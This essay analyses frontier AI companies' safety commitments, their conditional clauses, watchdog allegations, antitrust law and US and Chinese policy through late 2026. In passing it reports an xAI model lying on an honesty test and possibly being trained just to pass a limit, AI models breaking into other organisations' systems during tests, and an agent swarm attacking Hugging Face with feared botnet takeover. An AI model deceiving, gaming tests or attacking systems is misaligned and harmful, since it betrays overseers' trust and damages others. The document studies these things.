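American nuclear power companies accepted far more intrusive inspections by their peers. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. Its teams, which include experienced staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant's performance.

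The political scientist Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' main reason to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant in the country, so a careless operator threatened all the others. INPO kept its detailed reports confidential, which made staff more willing to discuss mistakes. But it told the chief executives how each plant had performed at a yearly meeting, where an executive with a poor grade had to face the peers whose business he was endangering.

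Stronger penalties backed up the peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer took INPO's evaluations into account, so bad performance could cost money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could also shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without getting enough improvement. The Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

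Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, which suggests that plants became better run. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because federal regulation tightened in the same years and operators gained experience. Peer inspection also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the federal regulator had missed.

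Frontier developers share the nuclear companies' main incentive, but their circumstances are otherwise less favourable. When INPO began, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company could let a visiting engineer copy its operator training without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal of money to a competitor, which is why AI companies have turned to non-profits for their evaluators.

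A non-profit modeled on INPO could do the work of the visiting engineers and give each AI developer's chief executive a confidential grade for every rival, based on common tests, without revealing the methods behind it. That would address the doubt in the stag hunt more directly than a redacted public report. But the non-profit cannot supply the pressure that made a bad grade matter, so an insurer, a large customer or a government would also have to act on the grades to change what a determined defector does.

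## How commitments made separately weaken

Frontier developers made most of their safety commitments without negotiating them with one another. Each company writes its own frontier safety policy, decides how to interpret it in difficult cases, and can change it later. Some companies have also made commitments that they may relax if their rivals do not match them.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels and requires safeguards for each. Under its section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own precautions prevent less harm once such a model exists. Before lowering them, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the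 overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when the framework appeared. The provision is much narrower than a general right to copy a careless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

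Google DeepMind described security as a collective action problem in a post on an earlier version of its policy (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* adds that some of the framework's measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This gives Google DeepMind a reason to want other developers to act, but it could also become a reason to wait for them. The passage doesn't specify when Google DeepMind would lower its own safeguards, so a rival cannot predict what it would do.

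Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

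The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix then lists three situations in which it promises more:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
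|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' risk reduction, and delay until it can |
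| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The table doesn't cover a close competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown, although that is when a developer is under most pressure to hurry. By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had kept the three promises unchanged and added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations.

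When secrecy leaves the two companies knowing nothing about their rivals, OpenAI's commitment stays in place, but Anthropic's second promise does not take effect. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has done worse, while Anthropic's promise applies only once it has strong evidence that its competitors have done well.

The wording may soon change again, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which makes it more tempting to match a less careful rival. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.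 The company was still using its 2025 framework, although it had written there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release, unlike its previous versions, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### How one mistaken report can release two developers

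Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each promises to test for eight weeks before a release, provided the other did so before its own last release. If both start with eight weeks, both can keep the promise indefinitely, because each sees the other keep it. In a stag hunt, this condition only puts in writing what a cautious developer would do anyway.

Now suppose A receives a false report that B tested its last model for only four weeks, and cuts its own testing to match.

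| Release | What the developer believes about its rival's last test | Its own test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, by A | Eight weeks (true) | Eight weeks |
| 2, by B | Eight weeks (true) | Eight weeks |
| 3, by A | Four weeks (false) | Four weeks |
| 4, by B | Four weeks (true) | Four weeks |
| 5, by A | Four weeks (true) | Four weeks |

Neither developer has knowingly broken its promise. A may discover its mistake after the fourth release, but by then B really has cut its testing. One of them would have to return to eight weeks of testing first, and neither promise requires that.

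The danger grows quickly with the number of developers if one careless rival is enough to release each of them from its commitment. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that a particular rival has cut its testing, and that these mistakes are independent. Two developers then have eight chances a year to make the mistake, and a 92 per cent chance of avoiding it all year. Six developers, each watching five others, have 120 chances to make it, and only a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it all year.

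OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival could stop this decline. Suppose A and B both adopt it and measure testing time in whole weeks. If A wrongly believes that B tested for four weeks, A must still test for at least five. B sees this and must test for at least six, then A for at least seven, which brings B back to eight. The duty to announce a change could stop the decline even faster, since B could show A its records before A released anything.

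But the requirement fails if developers consistently underestimate each other's testing. If each thinks the other tests for two weeks less than it does, B's eight weeks look like six to A, so A feels safe testing for seven. Those seven look like five to B, which then tests for six. Testing shrinks by a week with each release until only one week is left, while each developer believes it is the more careful of the two. This mistake is easy to make because a company knows about all of its own testing but sees only what its rival publishes.

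### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

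The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 per cent.

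OpenAI's score means that it published sufficient evidence on 25 of the 30 questions, but it could have kept the other five promises without documenting them. A company may protect its weights well and say little about how, since the details would help a thief. Some of the eleven companies also do little model development and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

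Some of the promises also required little. Those made by the first seven signatories covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, so a signatory whose models stayed below that level had no obligations under them. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they required each company to publish a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted three companies that already had detailed policies among the sixteen that first signed. METR's later list has twelve developers, ten of them from the original sixteen. xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late, according to *AI companies are testing the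 limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Most of the companies therefore published something, but it is much harder to tell whether they kept the more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed their own limits.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on their published policies and practices and on their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, none of the eight companies received more than a C+ overall. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and most of the others were in the D range. The grades reflect how good the experts think a company's practices are, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still get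 a D. The grades predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge.

Even a perfect public record would leave outsiders unsure about what happened inside a company, such as whether a safeguard was running on the day someone misused a model. Anthropic now publishes goals and reports on its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. This is useful information, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

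### Alleged violations and the companies' replies

The Midas Project looks for cases in which a company's conduct seems to conflict with its own policy. Gallagher's article describes four:

| Company | Allegation | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework requires against a misaligned model | The wording was ambiguous, and the requirement applies only to models that can also act by themselves for long periods |
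| Google | It released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations | The evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied, and additional ones confirmed that the new version was safe |
| xAI | It released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on a test of honesty, a week after setting a limit of 50 per cent | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
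| Anthropic | It wrote a separate, thinner policy to comply with California law, then dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary one | Its voluntary policy should focus on the most serious risks, so separate documents cover other legal requirements |

The critics have the better argument about the text of OpenAI's framework. The column listing the required safeguards calls for protection against misalignment whenever a model rated High for cybersecurity is in large-scale use inside the company, and sets no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the column describing the risk mentions models that can act autonomously for long periods. But OpenAI told the critics that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so under its own reading it could not easily establish whether the rule applied.

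The case against Google rests partly on inference. The new Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. Google may have evaluated it properly without publishing the results, but outsiders can't confirm that.

xAI's case is the clearest because its rule was a number. A company can still escape a precise limit by deciding that it does not cover a particular model. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just under the limit, which could mean that xAI made the model more honest or that it trained the model until it passed.

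Four cases chosen by a watchdog cannot show how often companies break their rules, or which company does so most. A company that publishes detailed reports also gives its critics more evidence. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relies on an admission on page 29 of OpenAI's safety report, and a more secretive company might have avoided the complaint by omitting that admission.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has two documents. It has published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation that includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company with this arrangement can weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it uses to comply with the law.

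### A voluntary programme without sanctions

Researchers have compared chemical companies' promises with their conduct. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and communication with their neighbours. Each company decided how to carry out the codes and reported on its own progress.

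In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They took the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to a public register from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with what they would expect from its size and line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average by this measure, and then improved more slowly than non-members. Members could still truthfully advertise progress because emissions were falling across the whole industry.

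King and Lenox attributed the result to the lack of sanctions. A company with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little, because the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes. By contrast, an insurer and a federal regulator backed the nuclear industry's inspectors.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that the programme raised members' toxic emissions relative to those of similar plants, but their separate research found that it reduced accidents. Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. AI companies may likewise keep promises to protect their model weights more reliably than promises to delay a profitable release for the sake of outsiders.

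The comparison also shows a weakness in the AI scorecards. A score based on published policies would probably have ranked Responsible Care's members above non-members, since members had adopted the codes. King and Lenox could compare the two groups' emissions instead, because the law required both to report them in the same way. Researchers have no similar register of how AI companies test, use and secure their unreleased models.

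### When changing a promise is reasonable

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he accepted that people could easily have got a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that the policy had been presented as unconditional, which made the change "massive". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

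Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so Karnofsky is right about the formal position. But the rivals, employees and lawmakers who had counted on the pause could no longer do so, and it made little difference to them whether Anthropic had broken the promise or withdrawn it.

The best argument for withdrawing a promise to pause is that if only careful companies keep it, a careless one can take the lead. Suppose developer A could release a powerful model now with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, or pause and reduce that risk to 2 per cent. Developer B might release its own model during the pause, with a 30 per cent risk. If only the first model released matters, pausing lowers the overall risk as long as B has less than about a 29 per cent chance of overtaking A. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead fits this reasoning, because a rival that far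 behind is unlikely to catch up.

The argument depends on how dangerous the rival's model is. If B's model carried a risk of 12 per cent, A should pause unless B had more than an 80 per cent chance of overtaking it. But each developer has to estimate the other's risk from outside. If each believes that its own risk is 10 per cent and the other's is 30, and each thinks the other could easily overtake it, neither will pause, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the risks.

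Karnofsky also argued, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old policy's rigid promises put the people who applied them under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, a company may look less carefully for danger if finding it would trigger such a slowdown.

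Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience, and some of its changes look like genuine learning. It used to repeat its main tests every three months, for example, but found that this left staff too little time to improve them, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six. The changes since then have gone in both directions:

| Version | Change | Effect |
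|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats its security has to withstand | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge, but added regular risk reports and some external review | Mixed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
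| 3.4, July 2026 | Required disclosure of redactions, but no longer shared unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Mixed |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change that loosened its commitments. For example, it argued that the threats its security standard addressed did not depend much on the few insiders capable of stealing a model. That may well be correct, but a company looking for an excuse could have given the same reason, and rivals cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

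Companies have slowed down without a binding pledge. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic did drop its pledge, but it announced a six-week training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading and acknowledged that slower launches had been costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a promised one while it lasts, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too has less assurance that it will continue.

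Companies could give rivals more assurance and still revise their commitments as they learn. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so other developers may get no warning. If it had to give 90 days' notice before loosening a commitment, it could still correct a bad rule, and its rivals would have time to object or offer to match the old promise before it lapsed.

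## Antitrust law and government policy

If a rival responded to such a notice by proposing to Anthropic that both companies keep their promises to pause, their agreement could violate American antitrust law. That law exists to make companies compete, and rivals who agree to develop their products more slowly are competing less, whatever their reasons. A government could order the same pause without raising an antitrust problem. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and an order that covered only American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals.

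### Why a joint slowdown can resemble a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Since almost every contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Under the *per se* rule, judges condemn certain agreements between competitors without examining their effects, above all agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

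Suppose developers A and B would each have released a new model in March, but agree to wait until September. For six months their customers pay for older models, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other's new model. The agreement is much like one between two oil companies to pump less oil. Felstead points out that the Supreme Court has called output restrictions "paradigmatic" restraints of trade.

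A and B would answer that they restricted output to prevent a disaster, whereas oil companies do it to raise prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that nobody can justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. A safety argument may therefore fail even under the rule of reason, unless A and B can show that their agreement also helps competition, for example by giving customers tested products they could not otherwise get.

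AI developers might find a better precedent in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The Court struck down the NCAA's limits on televised college football games, but it declined to apply the *per se* rule because teams must agree on some rules to have a game. The comparison is weak because AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on anything.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both sue over antitrust violations, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. A company that persuades one official that its pause is harmless could still face a case from another party.

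### Warnings, tests and release dates

"Safety cooperation" covers activities with very different legal risks:

| What rivals agree to do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, flaws and incidents | Each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge | Low, if they share only technical details |
| Use the same safety tests | Customers can compare products, but the tests could exclude a competitor or reveal a company's plans | Moderate, depending on who sets the tests and what follows a failure |
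| Delay releases or limit training | Customers lose the benefit of rivals trying to overtake each other | High, and a court might apply the *per se* rule |

These ratings are estimates, because no court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers. An agreement's wording would matter a great deal. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

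A common test can also become a limit on output. If two developers agree that neither will release a model that fails the test, they have agreed to restrict what they sell. They remain independent if each decides for itself what to do about the result.

Felstead examines this problem through a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities would lead other developers to pause work on similar models. There is no agreement and little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a contract to pause carries considerable risk. In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another developer. Felstead thinks this could still function as a joint restraint, but that objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen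 the case for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason. Obeying a law that requires the pause doesn't violate antitrust law.

Two recent cases about hotel prices show how uncertain the auditor's legal position is. Casino hotels in Atlantic City allegedly gave private data to the same software company and followed its recommendations on room rates. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against them, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying data too. In 2025 another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An evaluator such as METR also receives private information from several rivals, and its legal risk would increase if it began advising them all on when to release their models.

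### What the existing protections cover

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some joint work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government of the venture, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them over it can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

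The Act would help OpenAI and Anthropic build a safety test together, but its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pacing agreement does. The Act also protects organisations that set standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might therefore have to give outsiders a real say to qualify for protection, and its founders could still face lawsuits over what they agreed there.

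Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. This could work well for a narrow plan, such as sharing test results through an intermediary. But the letter doesn't stop a customer or a state from suing. Courts may still find such guidance persuasive, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' articles.

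The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. In 2015, Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. By the same reasoning, AI developers could share methods of defeating a model's safeguards. That reasoning gives little support to a joint decision on how much computing power to use for training.

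Some senators have tried to create an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the work on the annual defence bill, an effort linked to the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff. Congress had not finished the bill by the start of December, so no exemption in it had become law.

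### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable.

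The subscribers first have to show there was an agreement. They point to the public support that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all gave Amodei on the day of his essay, and to the employees' statement in July. But companies may respond to the same events in similar ways without agreeing to, and the Supreme Court has held that such parallel behaviour is not enough by itself. Altman's public "I agree" could mean that he accepted an offer or merely that he shared an opinion.

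They must also show that they lost something. In a separate case described by Legal 500, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may have a more concrete example, since OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI cited its own safety concerns, and the subscribers would have to connect the decision to an agreement with rivals.

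### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that the government mediate talks between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win.

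Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that an exemption is needed, though for different reasons:

| Official | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC | An exemption combined with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Lina Khan, former chair of the FTC | Existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products, including AI |
| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in September | Existing law leaves room for safety work, and any developer with a concern "would get a meeting" |
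| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the same division | Companies can make safe products without coordinating, and the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety |

Other critics think the request is a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", though they see a place for properly structured safety talks. Antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that suppressed competition.

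The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Woodward and Kanter are right that developers can share warnings and work on tests together under existing law. But neither has said that rivals may agree to slow down, which is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection. Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption is also more convincing for evaluators and safety standards than for joint limits on training.

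So far, antitrust law has visibly prevented very little coordination. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a week after the subscribers sued, and the companies kept planning their standards body. Lawyers may have privately talked executives out of other agreements, but the main evidence for this is what companies say about their fears.

A developer can delay a release, admit evaluators, publish its safety thresholds or limit its own training on its own initiative. It has to be more careful about publicly offering to slow down if others do. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, an advertising company that had used a call with investors to signal to its only major rival that it would stop a price war if the rival did. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. That case was about prices, but a chief executive who publicly offers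 to delay a release if rivals delay theirs would be taking a similar risk.

Competitors also have broad freedom to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain them all. AI companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to order a slowdown that they could not agree to among themselves without antitrust risk.

### What Washington has refused and what it might require

Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown on 14 September. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also said the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*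 (2026).

His administration had used such powers in June, when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. The government removed the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials can evidently slow a release within weeks, but companies can't plan around controls that change so quickly, and rivals not subject to them may gain customers in the meantime.

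After the companies signed the White House Accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Ferguson is one of its vice chairs (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so an official who is suspicious of an antitrust exemption will help shape the government's wider policy.

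Congress was considering several bills, but only California had passed the measures in this table:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Requires incident reports and outside reviews; lets the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; under revision in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Requires developers to be able to shut down advanced systems | Introduced in July |
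| Duty of care, US Senate | Requires developers to show that they take reasonable precautions; allows government auditors to test products | Senators were negotiating it in September |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Set up certification of independent AI evaluators and registration of AI auditors | Signed in September |

In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

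Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported, citing the office of the bill's co-author Lori Trahan, that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have brought frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require audits of AI that helps to build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

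These measures would reduce the advantage of skipping safety work, because every large developer would have to pay for reviews and precautions. California's certification scheme could also help rivals trust each other's evaluators. But none of the four would require all developers to slow down together. Even the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development would apply only to a company whose own actions were dangerous, so its competitors could continue.

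### A rival outside the agreement

Chinese state media were suspicious of Amodei's proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily calling it a "club" that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Their suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate first and keep their lead over China.

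Their hostility does not mean that China rejects AI safety rules in general. In September, it issued the third version of its own AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". Such talks could help each government learn what the other fears, but an agreement to talk doesn't limit what either country's companies build.

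If only American companies slow down, they use up their lead over Chinese developers. Suppose that lead is nine months, so a Chinese developer would need nine months at today's pace to reach the American companies' current position. The table shows how long they could slow down before the Chinese developer caught up. The last column shows how much extra time the American companies would gain for safety work, compared with making the same progress at full speed.

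| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until the lead is gone | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | Full speed | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | Full speed | 18 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | Three-quarters speed | 36 months | 18 months |
| Half speed | Half speed | The lead remains | No fixed limit |

If China continues at full speed, American companies can gain no more time than their lead, however much they slow down. An American company that expects China to catch up also has less reason to honour a domestic pledge, since its restraint might only change which country takes the risk. The case for restraint is stronger if China slows too. That could happen without an agreement if Chinese developers depend on copying American methods or can't get enough chips.

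The reply to this worry is that the lead over China is large enough for developers to slow down. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten them. He points to revenues and test scores but doesn't estimate the lead in months. A nine-month lead would allow a single 90-day wait, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

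Export controls on chips could make the lead last longer, but American policy on them has been inconsistent. Records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had been delivered by then. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of H200s to China. In November, members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

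Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, such a ban would give an outsider no reason to join, because it would apply to Chinese developers even if they agreed to slow down. The United States could instead offer chips in exchange for limits it could verify. But if China later broke the agreement, it would already have the chips.

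## The attempt to slow frontier AI, September to December 2026

The heads of the largest American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, despite antitrust law and the lack of a deal with China. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

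### Three endorsements and an accord

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he feared no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, MyJoyOnline reported. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards and limits within democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to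 the first step, which it could take alone.

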